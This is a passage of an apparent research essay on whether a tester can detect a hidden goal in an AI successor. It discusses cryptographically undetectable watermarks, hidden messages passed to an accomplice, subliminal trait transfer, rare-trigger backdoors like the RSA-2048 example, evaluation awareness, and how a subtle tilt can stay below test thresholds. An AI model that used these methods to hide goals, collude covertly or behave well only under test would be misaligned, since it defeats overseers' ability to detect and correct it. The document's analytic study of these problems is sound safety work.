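The successor could have a similar fault. Suppose a secret coin toss during training determined whether it would rule for A in every balanced case or for B in every one. Across many training runs, the first ruling would be for A half the time, just as with honest successors. But if B submits two balanced cases and gives a score of 1 when both rulings favour the same party and 0 otherwise, the average is 1 for these successors and 1/2 for honest ones. The theorem applies unchanged if each "input" is a pair of cases, or a batch of a thousand. An undetectable goal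 therefore can't measurably affect the pattern of rulings either, if B can compute a score for the pattern and sample batches like those in real use.

### From detectable to detected

The theorem shows that an efficient test exists, but not that anyone will run it or that running it is practical. A polynomial-time test could take n¹⁰ steps, which is 10²⁰ for a 100-bit key. Finding a tilt of one in a million would take about 2.7 trillion balanced cases, which may be more than B can run.

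The conditions can also fail. The successor that waits for the river basin may rule evenly on every case in B's sample. B also may not know what an honest successor would do outside balanced cases. If the altered successor postpones 12% of hearings, B can measure that rate precisely and still not know whether it is too high.

Even when all four conditions hold, the tester has to choose a score that the goal affects. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) shows how much depends on that choice. In a hidden instruction, Amram told a small open-weight assistant, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so in this situation, so it should act helpful, harmless and honest. The assistant then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Amram removed any answer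 that contained telltale words or that a model acting as judge found harmful or unlike an ordinary assistant's reply.

Amram scored the remaining answers with Olmo's base model, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. The model calculated each answer's probability after a description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and again after a neutral description. The score was the difference between the two log probabilities, summed over 30 answers.

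Amram reports the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen batch from the altered model gets a higher score than one from the comparison model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The base model's scores reached 0.94. Amram also showed two assistant models the instructions and answers and asked them which instructions had produced each answer. GPT-4.1 reached 0.48, and the Olmo assistant that had written the answers reached 0.36. A tester who relied on either would have missed the hidden intention, although the same 30 answers contained enough information to reveal it.

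Much of this success comes from adding up many weak scores. In another of Amram's experiments, the assistant had a hidden instruction to love either owls or trains, and it produced only sequences of numbers. The base model's score for one sequence gave an AUC of 0.62, and the total for 30 sequences gave 0.96. The square-root rule predicts about 0.95 for 30 such scores if they are independent and follow bell curves of equal width.

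On the same assumption, an AUC of 0.94 means a tester using the best possible threshold would wrongly flag about 14% of honest models and miss about 14% of models with a hidden goal. Cutting both error rates to 5% would take about 70 answers instead of 30. To set the threshold, the tester would also need to know how an honest model scores.

One of the failed classifiers shows the value of that knowledge. When Amram asked the Olmo assistant to separate number sequences by the owl-loving model from those by a model without a hidden instruction, its AUC was 0.02, which means it separated the two groups almost perfectly but had them the wrong way round. Amram didn't reverse the scores, because a tester would need labelled examples to know to do so. Someone with a batch of sequences known to come from the model without the instruction could have reversed them and had an excellent test.

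These results come from small models with an instruction in their prompt, and nobody had designed the hidden intentions to evade this scoring method. The method also needs a description of the intention to look for. It failed when the assistant wrote number sequences, where the base model's AUC for distinguishing a secret wish to harm the user from a secret wish to befriend them was 0.52, indistinguishable from chance.

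A better score might have helped there, but a tester cannot compute every score. The owner of an undetectable watermark can use the key to compute a score that clearly separates marked outputs from unmarked ones, while any score that B can efficiently compute changes by at most a negligible amount.

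## Effects that only the holder of a key can see

An altered model can differ greatly from an honest one without measurably changing any score that B can compute. Only someone who holds a secret key, or who has time to try every possible key, would notice the difference.

### Statistical and computational distance

Statistical distance, another name for total variation distance, allows testers unlimited time. Computational distance counts only efficient testers, and it can be far smaller.

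An efficient tester's advantage can be much smaller than the statistical distance, as it is with a pseudorandom generator. This is an efficient algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a longer string, which no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. Suppose it turns 100 random bits into 200. It can then produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ strings of that length. A tester who could list those outputs would recognise every generated string and would mistake a random string for a generated one with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the statistical distance is almost 1, the maximum. But making the list takes about 10³⁰ steps, and every efficient tester's advantage is negligible.

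In *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*, Goldreich (1990) proved that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if there are two efficiently samplable distributions that are statistically different but computationally indistinguishable. "Statistically different" means that the distance between them stays above one over some fixed polynomial. Without the sampling condition, a counting argument shows that such pairs exist even if generators don't. The condition matters here because a model has to produce its outputs in a feasible time.

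The generator itself proves one direction of the theorem. For the other, Goldreich starts with two distributions, X and Y, that differ statistically but look alike to efficient tests. He groups the samples into large batches, so that even a small difference per sample makes the X batches almost entirely different from the Y batches. No efficient test can tell whether the batches are labelled correctly, with 0 for X and 1 for Y, or by coin toss. But a correct label adds almost no randomness, because the batch already determines it, whereas a coin toss adds a full bit. A correctly labelled batch therefore appears to contain about one more bit of randomness than it does. An earlier result by Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby turns any such false appearance into a pseudorandom generator.

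Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most of modern cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist. If they didn't, an efficient test could find any noticeable trace in a batch of outputs, at least at some key lengths.

### How many samples an efficient tester needs

A model can leave traces that efficient tests only partly detect. Marcussen and colleagues define the pseudo-Hellinger distance to measure only the detectable part. Let X₀ and X₁ be the two distributions being compared, s the maximum size of the tester's circuit, and γ a small allowance for error. A stand-in for X₀ is any distribution that no circuit of size at most s can tell from X₀ with an advantage above γ, and likewise for X₁. The pseudo-Hellinger distance δ is the smallest Hellinger distance between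 a stand-in for X₀ and a stand-in for X₁.

The ordinary Hellinger distance between generated strings and truly random ones is almost 1, but δ is zero because the truly random distribution can stand in for both.

Marcussen and colleagues prove that the limits on what k samples can reveal also apply to efficient testers, with δ replacing the ordinary Hellinger distance and a small correction for γ. A circuit of size s has an advantage of at most √(2kδ²) + 2kγ, and a polynomially larger circuit can achieve at least 1 − e^(−kδ²) − 2kγ.

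When γ is small enough to ignore, an efficient tester therefore needs a number of samples proportional to 1/δ².

For example, suppose the altered successor rules for A in 51% of balanced cases and also takes the random choices in its wording from a pseudorandom generator. An efficient tester can't distinguish it from a model with the same tilt but truly random wording. The squared Hellinger distance between that model and an honest successor is about 0.00005, so an efficient tester needs on the order of 20,000 rulings, the same as if the wording were honest. A tester with unlimited time might need only one ruling, if its text were long enough.

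The proof sorts all possible outputs into a limited number of groups, chosen so that the two stand-ins are identical within each group. The only useful information in an output is therefore its group, which a fairly small circuit can compute. The circuit then calculates how much more likely the whole sequence of groups is under one distribution than under the other. This proves that a good test exists, but B would still have to find the right groups.

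### Keys in ordinary answers

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate step picks one at random according to these probabilities. With two possible tokens, the first having probability 0.7, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs the first token if the number is below 0.7.

In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) replace these random numbers with the output of a pseudorandom function, which combines a secret key with a label to give a number that looks random to anyone without the key. The number still falls below 0.7 about seven times in ten, so the text looks the same. But someone with the key can recalculate the numbers and check whether the text follows them. They check with a score that averages 1 per choice in unrelated text and about 1.69 in watermarked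 text if every choice is between two equally likely options. Over 100 such choices, the total averages 100 for unrelated text, typically varying by about 10, and 169 for watermarked text.

The numbers also have to change from one reply to the next, or the model would repeat itself. The scheme therefore generates the opening of each reply with true randomness and uses that opening as a label for the rest. With these changing labels, the watermark is undetectable.

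The watermark shows that sampling does not always expose a hidden mechanism that acts on ordinary inputs. It needs no trigger, and the key affects most of the words in a long reply. If the owner publishes the key, though, anyone can compute the watermark score and recognise the marked model.

Many other watermarks change the probabilities, for instance by favouring a chosen half of the vocabulary. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) points out that any such distortion makes a watermark detectable, and lists several well-known schemes with this flaw.

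*Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) extends the undetectable scheme to carry a message. In its demonstration, the language model Llama 2 writes an email asking a professor for an easier exam. The sender wants to remain anonymous, but the text encodes the sender's initials in 10 bits. Someone with the key can read them without knowing the prompt. The hidden message can grow in proportion to the length of the reply, and nobody without the key can tell that a reply contains one.

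Both schemes need randomness in the model's replies. If an honest model always gives the same answer to a question, any change to that answer is visible, and the answer can't carry a hidden message. Christ and colleagues measure this randomness by the empirical entropy of a reply, the number of fair coin tosses it would take to produce something equally improbable. A reply with probability 1/8 has an empirical entropy of 3 bits. If a noticeable share of replies have a watermark and at most t bits of entropy, a tester can detect the watermark with a number of questions that grows exponentially in t. A one-word ruling in a balanced case has one bit, so a few repetitions are enough, but if the written reasons have 300 bits, the test would take too many repetitions to be feasible.

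A tester with unlimited time can detect a watermark of this kind by collecting replies and trying every key, unless the key is so long that the model never reuses any part of it. In that case, the model's outputs have exactly the same distribution as an honest model's, but the key holder can still recognise them. When the model does reuse parts of the key, the number of replies the tester needs grows only polynomially with the key's length, but the number of keys to try doubles with each extra bit.

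All this assumes that A controls how the successor picks its words. If B runs the successor's weights on its own computers, B can supply its own random numbers, and the key has no effect. A's engineers could try to build the key into the weights, so that the next-token probabilities depend on it, but Christ and colleagues prove that if a tester can fix the opening of a reply, an undetectable scheme must leave those probabilities almost unchanged.

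B could use the same fact to remove a watermark from a successor on A's computers by requesting one token at a time and resubmitting the text so far as a fixed opening. In 2023, Christ and colleagues estimated that this would raise the price of an 8,000-token GPT-4 reply from $0.48 to about $960.

### Certifying everything a model writes

B could try to rule out any hidden trace by certifying that the successor's outputs come from the honest distribution. The classical tests for this need about √(2ⁿ) samples for n-bit outputs, or about 10¹⁵ for 100-bit outputs, because they have to reject every possible impostor distribution, including those that no computer could generate.

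*Cryptographic Conditions for Efficient Testing of Distributions and Quantum States* (Cavalar, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) considers only impostors that an efficient program can produce, but allows an impostor's samples to depend on one another. A tester with unlimited time then needs only a polynomial number of samples. But an efficient test exists for every efficiently samplable distribution if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

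If one-way functions exist, the obstacle applies to every samplable distribution whose entropy grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n. The proof replaces the honest program's random bits with the output of a pseudorandom generator. The resulting impostor is statistically far from the original, but no efficient tester can tell them apart. Every sufficiently varied honest model therefore has an undetectable impostor, whereas Goldreich's theorem only provides some pair of distributions that efficient tests can't separate. So B can't certify everything about the successor's written reasons from samples, however many it reads.

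But B doesn't need to certify everything. Like any undetectable change, the impostor's wording barely affects any score that can be computed efficiently, including B's share of the land and water in cases that B can sample. The impossibility result matters to B only if the hidden difference is useful to someone, and only a key holder can use it.

### A secret way of breaking ties

Suppose an honest successor tosses a coin in balanced cases, and A's engineers replace the coin with a secret function of the case file. The function picks A for half of the files and B for the other half, in a pattern that only the key holder can predict. If B submits a thousand different files, the rulings look like coin tosses.

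B can catch this by submitting the same file twice. An unaltered successor tosses a fresh coin for each ruling, so its two rulings match half the time, while the altered successor's always match. If B does this with ten files, an unaltered successor would give matching rulings on all ten only about once in a thousand tests. The check fails if the agreed design has the successor rule consistently on the same file, perhaps by applying a standard scrambling function to it. Replacing that function with another then produces no difference that B can measure.

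A still wins only half if it waits for the rulings, so to gain an advantage it has to use its ability to predict them. For example, A could draft ten versions of the same complaint and file one that the function decides in its favour. All ten versions would lose in only one of 1,024 disputes, so A would win about 99.9% of the balanced cases it files.

At that point anyone can see the effect. Twenty straight wins in balanced cases would happen by chance less than one time in a million, and B can count them without a key. B's earlier tests would still have missed the problem, because A had not selected B's test files. The key also gives A little advantage while B can query the successor freely, since B can then try out ten drafts of its own. The key becomes dangerous once private testing ends and only A can still predict the rulings.

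### Messages to an accomplice

The successor could also leave its rulings unchanged and use its written reasons to pass information to A. Suppose B confidentially tells the successor the lowest price B would accept for a piece of land. The successor hides this figure in the reasons for an unrelated ruling, and A reads it with the key and later offers a little more than the minimum.

Paraphrasing the reasons before A sees them might destroy the message, but some hidden marks survive editing. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) describes how to construct an undetectable watermark that a key holder can still recognise after someone replaces part of the text.

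B can measure the leak when A acts on it. Suppose A's honest estimates would come close to B's secret minimum in one negotiation out of ten, and the leak raises this to five. After ten negotiations, B can expect about five close offers, while honest guessing would produce five or more in only about one of every 600 such series. A can lower the risk of detection by using the information less often, but then it gains less.

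Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, turn this idea into a general measure. (Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one.) Classical tests compare a suspicious text with normal text, but Anwar and colleagues argue that nobody knows what normal reasoning by a language model looks like. They therefore measure how much the text improves the decisions of two readers. The receiver may know the code, and the sentinel is a trusted model with similar abilities that doesn't. If I_rec and I_sen are the improvements in their results, such as gains in accuracy, the steganographic gap is

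Δ = I_rec − I_sen.

Dividing the gap by I_rec gives the share of the text's value that only the receiver can use.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track a series of coin flips in its written reasoning, using "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Reading the reasoning raised this model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A model trained without code words gained little from reading it, for a normalised gap of 0.92. A sentinel that had learned only "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points, for a gap of 0.29. These codes are far weaker than cryptographic ones. In a related test with only "Sun" and "Moon", when the sentinel had more time to think, it worked out the meaning of the words more often and the gap shrank.

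The result also depends on what the receiver wants to know. Anwar and colleagues used a simple letter cipher to disguise the words in solutions to maths problems, leaving the digits unchanged. The gap was close to zero when the receiver wanted the answers, because the digits were enough. But it rose sharply as more words were disguised when the receiver wanted to know whether the writer had mentioned being under evaluation. B would therefore have to guess what A wants the message for.

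A text can be harmful even when the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues also trained a model to write summaries of loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, without mentioning nationality. The model then used the tone to decide the loans. An ordinary sentinel got at least as much information from the summaries as the model did, so there was no private code. The decisions were still discriminatory, and a bank could have found this by comparing approval rates for the two groups.

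Anwar and colleagues say that the method can detect even perfectly hidden messages, because it measures what the receiver does with them. The tester must be able to show the same text to both readers, observe their decisions safely and see the effects within the test. In the coin-flip experiments, the model that wrote the text also read it, so the researchers could run the receiver themselves. B can't run A, so it has to wait for A's real decisions, and A may save the information for a negotiation ten years away.

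### Favouring the members of a secret list

Suppose the successor also settles disputes between private claimants, and A gives it a secret list of 1% of the claimants. When a dispute is nearly tied, a claimant on the list wins 60% of the time against one who isn't. This doesn't change the total number of wins for plaintiffs or defendants, as long as listed claimants appear equally often on both sides.

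If every claimant appears only once and A picked the list with a pseudorandom function, an efficient tester without the key cannot detect the favouritism. Before the ruling, either claimant in a nearly tied dispute is equally likely to be on the list, so the list favours neither on average, and neither claimant has a second case to compare the ruling with. But a useful list would probably contain A's allies, who may share a home region, a profession or an employer. If the case files include any such feature, B can compare win rates between groups that differ in it, without the list.

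B can also find the favouritism if it can invent disputes and reuse names. It submits 1,000 nearly tied disputes for each of 500 names, against different opponents. Half of the disputes are copies of the other half with the two claimants' names swapped, so small differences in the merits cancel out. With an honest successor, each name wins about 500 disputes, and chance typically moves this by at most about 16. A listed name wins about 600. If B flags every name with more than 570 wins, it will almost never flag an unlisted name, and it will catch about 97% of the listed names it tests. A sample of 500 names will include at least one listed name more than 99% of the time.

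B can do this without the key, but it takes half a million test disputes. If someone leaks the list, 270 nearly tied disputes between members and non-members are enough, because B can then directly count how often members win.

A shorter list is harder to find. If it has ten names out of a billion, B will almost certainly test none of them, and the names work like rare triggers.

### Traits that pass through training data

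Language models don't usually hide information well without a cryptographic scheme to help them. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave models a secret word in a prompt before they wrote stories. The word influenced the stories' themes, and other models could detect it. Adding a decoy word helped only partly. With DeepSeek and Opus, leakage of the real secret fell by 16 to 19 percentage points, and the decoy leaked instead. The secrets were single English words and the tasks were creative writing, so more restricted kinds of text might leak less.

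Training data can also carry a trait without any visible sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't purely numbers in the required format, then trained a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards. Cloud and colleagues could not reliably detect the preference by inspecting the numbers, even with the help of language models.

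The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about models that start from the same weights. If the first model takes a small training step towards some trait, a small step towards imitating its outputs moves the second model towards the first, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to more realistic training data and made it work across different models, including GPT-4.1. They report that filters failed to remove the harmful influence even when the defender knew exactly how the attacker had added it. Having another model paraphrase every example did not stop it either.

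These results show that particular checks failed, whereas a cryptographic proof would show that every efficient check must fail. In the owl experiment, anyone with the original model can run an efficient check by training a copy on the suspicious numbers and asking for its favourite animal, which is how Cloud and colleagues measured the effect. Amram's scores also distinguished owl-loving from train-loving sequences without training on the data. The shared starting weights are a little like a key, because a model without them learns much less from the numbers. But whoever trains the second model must have those weights, so they can run the check if they think to ask about owls.

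## Goals that act only some of the time

B's test works only if B samples the inputs on which the goal acts. A constant tilt acts on all of them and a signature backdoor on almost none, but a goal can also fall in between. A successor might favour A only in disputes over water, for example. Suppose a goal acts on a fraction q of ordinary inputs and raises the average score by d on those. Its average effect over all inputs is then

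ε = qd.

### Frequency against size

The number of cases B needs depends on whether it can recognise the goal's effect in a single ruling. In plainly one-sided disputes, one wrong ruling can be enough. The chance that k random cases include no such ruling is (1 − q)ᵏ, which falls to 5% when k is about 3/q. For q = 0.001, that is about 3,000 cases.

The same formula limits what B can conclude from a clean record. After k cases without a suspicious ruling, B can be 95% confident only that q is below 3/k, so after 100 clean cases a hidden goal could still act about 3% of the time. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), who try to predict a model's behaviour from its internal workings, have a rule against assuming that a model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs.

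In balanced cases, B has to rely on the average, which takes about 2.7/(qd)² cases. If the successor always rules for A in one in 1,000 balanced cases, then d = 0.5 and B needs 10.8 million cases instead of 3,000.

A's engineers can get the same average gain from a small tilt in every case or a large tilt in a few. In each row of this table, A wins five extra cases per 1,000.

| Share of balanced cases affected (q) | Tilt in those cases (d) | Random balanced cases needed | Cases needed if B tests only affected cases |
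|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 108,000 | 108,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 108,000 | 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 108,000 | 5 |

In the last row, the successor always rules for A in affected cases, whereas an honest one would rule for A in five out of five only 3% of the time. Concentrating the goal doesn't make it harder to find in the overall average, and makes it far easier to find for a tester who tests affected cases. If B can recognise affected cases but can't write new ones, it can still pick them out of a random sample of about 10,800 cases in the second row and 500 in the third.

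### Conditions that a tester can produce

B can easily produce many of the conditions that a goal might depend on, such as a topic, a date or a named party. If B suspects that the successor favours A in disputes over water, it can write 1,080 balanced disputes over water and count the rulings for each side.

B can break cryptographic undetectability without guessing the condition. If q and d are each at least one over some polynomial, so is their product, and B will find the effect by randomly sampling a polynomial number of cases. Guessing the condition reduces that number by a factor of up to 1/q², which is a million when q = 0.001.

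If no efficient tester can produce the condition, then the condition, like a valid signature, can hold on only a negligible share of ordinary inputs. The goal is then a backdoor with a rare trigger. The cryptographic proofs may protect it, but it no longer measurably affects everyday rulings.

This dilemma applies to every goal as long as B's test cases and the successor's real work come from the same distribution. But a condition may later arise that B can't produce today, and the successor may be able to distinguish B's cases from real ones.

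### The factors of a published number

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a challenge to find its two prime factors. Anyone can check a proposed answer with one multiplication, but finding the answer is infeasible with publicly known methods.

Paul Christiano used RSA-2048 to show how adversarial training can fail. In adversarial training, a second model searches for inputs that make the first one misbehave, and the trainers penalise the first model when it does. A commenter on the post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes Christiano's example of a model that behaves badly when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 and well otherwise. An adversary could understand this model perfectly and still be unable to write an input that triggers the bad behaviour, because it doesn't know the factors. If someone publishes them, the model will start to misbehave in real use.

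*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post that builds on Christiano's work, extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. It also mentions a more ordinary condition, the date. B can type a false date into a case file, but if the successor also reads the news, B would have to fabricate convincing news from the future. *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* treats RSA-2048 as the clearest case of a wider problem, which is that the future will contain many things testers can't predict or simulate.

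In the factoring example, q is zero while B is testing. Suppose someone publishes the factors in 2035 and they begin to appear in one case file out of 100. B then has the factors too and can paste them into test cases. If the successor always rules for A when the factors are present, B will detect this with five balanced cases. Even without suspecting the factors, B could find the effect by sampling current case files. The danger is in the rulings the successor makes before B tests it again, especially if B has agreed to be bound by them and can't withdraw.

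Christiano's example is about searching for a bad input, and a model can fail in this way without concealing anything. If B could read the successor's weights well enough to find a check for the factors of RSA-2048, it could reject the successor without having to trigger the check. One commenter suggests letting the adversary make small changes to the model's internals, which might directly switch on the bad behaviour. Another replies that the check could be too obfuscated for any small change to switch the behaviour on.

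Christiano's own remedy is to let the adversary describe a bad input without producing it, for example as "a case file that contains the factors of RSA-2048". *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* then estimates the risk as the probability that some input in real use fits the description, multiplied by the probability that the model misbehaves if one does. The first probability corresponds to q. The second is harder to estimate because nobody can produce such an input to test the model on. It has to be estimated from an understanding of the model's internals, and the post acknowledges that much depends on how well the available tools withstand a model that tries to deceive them.

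Another approach is to check each input for the triggering condition as the model receives it. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* recommends this, and it is the task in the game that Christiano, Hilton and colleagues analysed. The defence that wins that game with unlimited time relies on the trigger being chosen at random. ARC doubts that it would work against a model that reasons carefully about when to act, and suggests that defenders may need information about how the model was trained.

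### A single decision that matters

Suppose the successor will decide 10,000 balanced disputes, and its only hidden act will be to give A the river basin. An honest successor would have given A the basin half the time, so the average effect per dispute is 0.5/10,000, or 0.00005. Detecting that effect by counting rulings would take about 1.1 billion cases drawn from the same mixture, but the successor will decide only 10,000. Afterwards, B can point only to one ruling for A in a balanced case, which doesn't show that the successor had a hidden goal.

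*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) separates low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the aim is good average performance, from high-stakes settings, where the aim is to avoid the worst failures. Counting rulings measures average performance. Ziegler argued in an interview (AXRP, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, 2022) that a very intelligent system with almost any influence on the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions.

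Rare failures are a problem even when each one is unmistakable. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a model that misbehaves at random with some unknown probability, the same in tests and in real use. Suppose every value of that probability is equally likely beforehand, and the model then passes n tests. The chance that it misbehaves at least once in m real uses is

m/(n + m + 1).

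If B runs as many tests as there will be real disputes and all of them are clean, the chance of at least one failure in the real disputes is still about one half. To bring it down to 1% over 10,000 disputes, B needs about 990,000 clean tests. According to the post, fewer would be enough if people could tolerate one or two failures, but losing the river basin even once would be unacceptable.

B can do much better by testing the decision it fears. It can invent river basins, write a balanced dispute over each, and submit five of these disputes. This should expose a successor that always gives A the basin, if it treats invented basins as it would a real one.

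### Models that can tell a test from real use

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) compares this problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. A successor that could tell test disputes from real ones might likewise rule evenly in every test.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts of AI interactions from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each one came from a test. They reported an AUC of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

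Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each of 12 models answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the output would go to a user or to an evaluator. The researchers chose the questions from a pool of 20, using the combination that worked best for each model on a separate part of the data. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored highest among that company's models.

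These figures measure what a model can do when asked. They don't measure how often models think about the question unprompted, or whether they act on the answer. Li and colleagues treat the figures as an upper limit on spontaneous awareness, on the untested assumption that the models answered honestly. The real transcripts came from public collections and may not resemble any company's traffic. The results also depend on which transcripts are used, because all the judging models rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models.

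Some models suggest, unprompted, that they are being evaluated. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

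A model can also register the difference without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, to find a direction in that activity that separated the two. When they used this direction to tell real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark, the AUC was above 0.7 at the best layer of each model. But when the models answered 1,000 of the benchmark questions three times each, a judging model found no stated awareness of a test in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal measure hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, so B can't rely on the successor's written reasons to learn whether it has recognised one.

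Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing models' internal signal for "this is a test" changed their safety-related behaviour. A model might even behave worse in a test because it concludes that nothing real is at stake. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often voiced suspicion of being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

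If the successor can only partly distinguish tests from real use, B's test still works but needs more cases. If a model's scores for tests and real use follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.89 means that it can sort transcripts with an error rate of about 19% for each. Suppose the successor could sort disputes as accurately, and tilted balanced cases by 0.05 only when it classified them as real use. The average tilt would be about 0.04 in real use and 0.01 in tests, and B would need about 29,000 test cases instead of 1,080.

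A more cautious successor could act only when it was nearly certain that it was in real use. If it had the same ability to tell tests from real use but mistook only 1% of tests for real use, it would also pass up about 72% of its real opportunities, and B would need about 10.8 million test cases. If it recognized every test, no number of tests would expose its goal.

### Sampling from real use

B can review 1,000 of last year's rulings, picked at random, instead of inventing cases. The successor could not have singled these cases out, because B chose them after it had ruled. Their topics, dates and stakes match its real work, and if it believed the cases were real, it was right. The premise that B samples the inputs on which the goal acts then holds again, at least for the past year. Measurements on the road exposed Volkswagen's diesels in the same way.

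But B can't order more real disputes. If the successor decides 2,000 balanced cases a year, B will wait more than 13 years for the 27,000 it needs to detect a tilt of 0.01. Real disputes also aren't labelled as balanced. If A wins 54% of last year's cases, A may have had the better case more often. B could check by resubmitting each file with the names swapped, but the swapped file is again a constructed test, and the successor may recognise it.

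Reviewing past rulings also finds the tilt only after A has benefited from it, which is too late for the river basin. If the tilt appears only under a condition that first arises next year, reviewing last year's rulings can't find it.

Testers can get some of the realism earlier by replaying old conversations. In 2025, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed removing the last reply from real conversations and having the new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues tested this and found that the rest of the conversation still showed signs of the model that had written it. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, how much a conversation looked like a test still depended on which company had made the original model.

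B could also mix tests with real cases so that the successor never knows which one it is facing. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, a theoretical paper, predicts that under this uncertainty a misaligned AI may sometimes reveal itself, or may behave as its principal (here, B) wants.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a model in this position that misbehaves at random for a chance of doing so in real use. Suppose B runs 10,000 tests before 10,000 real disputes, makes the tests indistinguishable from the real disputes, and rejects the successor at the first unmistakable act of favouritism. If the successor shows favouritism at the rate that gives it the best overall chance, it has a 50% chance of passing every test and then a 50% chance of showing favouritism at least once in real use, or 25% overall. With 990,000 tests, its best overall chance falls to about 0.4%,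 and a successor using the best rate would fail the tests 63% of the time.

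## Subtle bias: how small it can be and how much it can gain

Even a successor that can't recognise tests can pass B's tests if its tilt is small enough. The table of sample sizes gave the number of cases B needs to find a tilt of a given size. A's engineers must instead guess how many tests B will run, then choose the largest tilt those tests will probably miss.

### How much evidence one ruling gives

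Relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly an average sample from one distribution counts as evidence against another. If outcome i has probability pᵢ under P and qᵢ under Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. In a balanced case, a tilted successor rules for A with probability ½ + ε and an honest one with probability ½, so

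D = (½ + ε) ln(1 + 2ε) + (½ − ε) ln(1 − 2ε) ≈ 2ε².

The slight evidence of a tilt from rulings for A is nearly cancelled by the slight evidence against one from rulings for B, so the average evidence per ruling depends on ε² rather than ε. A tilt of 0.01 gives about 0.0002 nats of evidence per ruling.

Relative entropy adds up over independent decisions, so n rulings give about 2nε² nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance, and so any tester's advantage, is at most √(D/2). For n rulings this gives

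advantage ≤ √(2nε²/2) = ε√n.

The Hellinger distance gives the same limit, which is fairly tight. When ε√n is 0.1, a tester who only counts rulings can reach an advantage of about 0.08.

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) expresses the limit in terms of a tester's errors. The probabilities of a false alarm and a missed detection add up to at least one minus the total variation distance. If that distance is 0.1, a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest successors will catch at most 15% of tilted ones.

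The tilt can vary from case to case. If case i has tilt εᵢ, the limit becomes √(Σεᵢ²). To keep this at 0.1, A's engineers can tilt 10,000 cases by 0.001 each and expect 10 extra wins, or tilt a single case by 0.1 and expect a tenth of a win. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for hidden radio signals: for a given limit on relative entropy, the sender gets the most total power by spreading it evenly.

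Spreading the tilt evenly is best only if all the cases are worth the same to A. Suppose one of the 10,000 is worth 1,000 times as much as each of the others. An even tilt then gains A the equivalent of 11 ordinary wins, while a tilt proportional to each case's value gains about 100, nearly all of it from the one large case. B can prevent this by including more large cases in its tests. With 100 of them, the tilt on each would have to fall to about 0.01.

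### Ten thousand tests and a billion decisions

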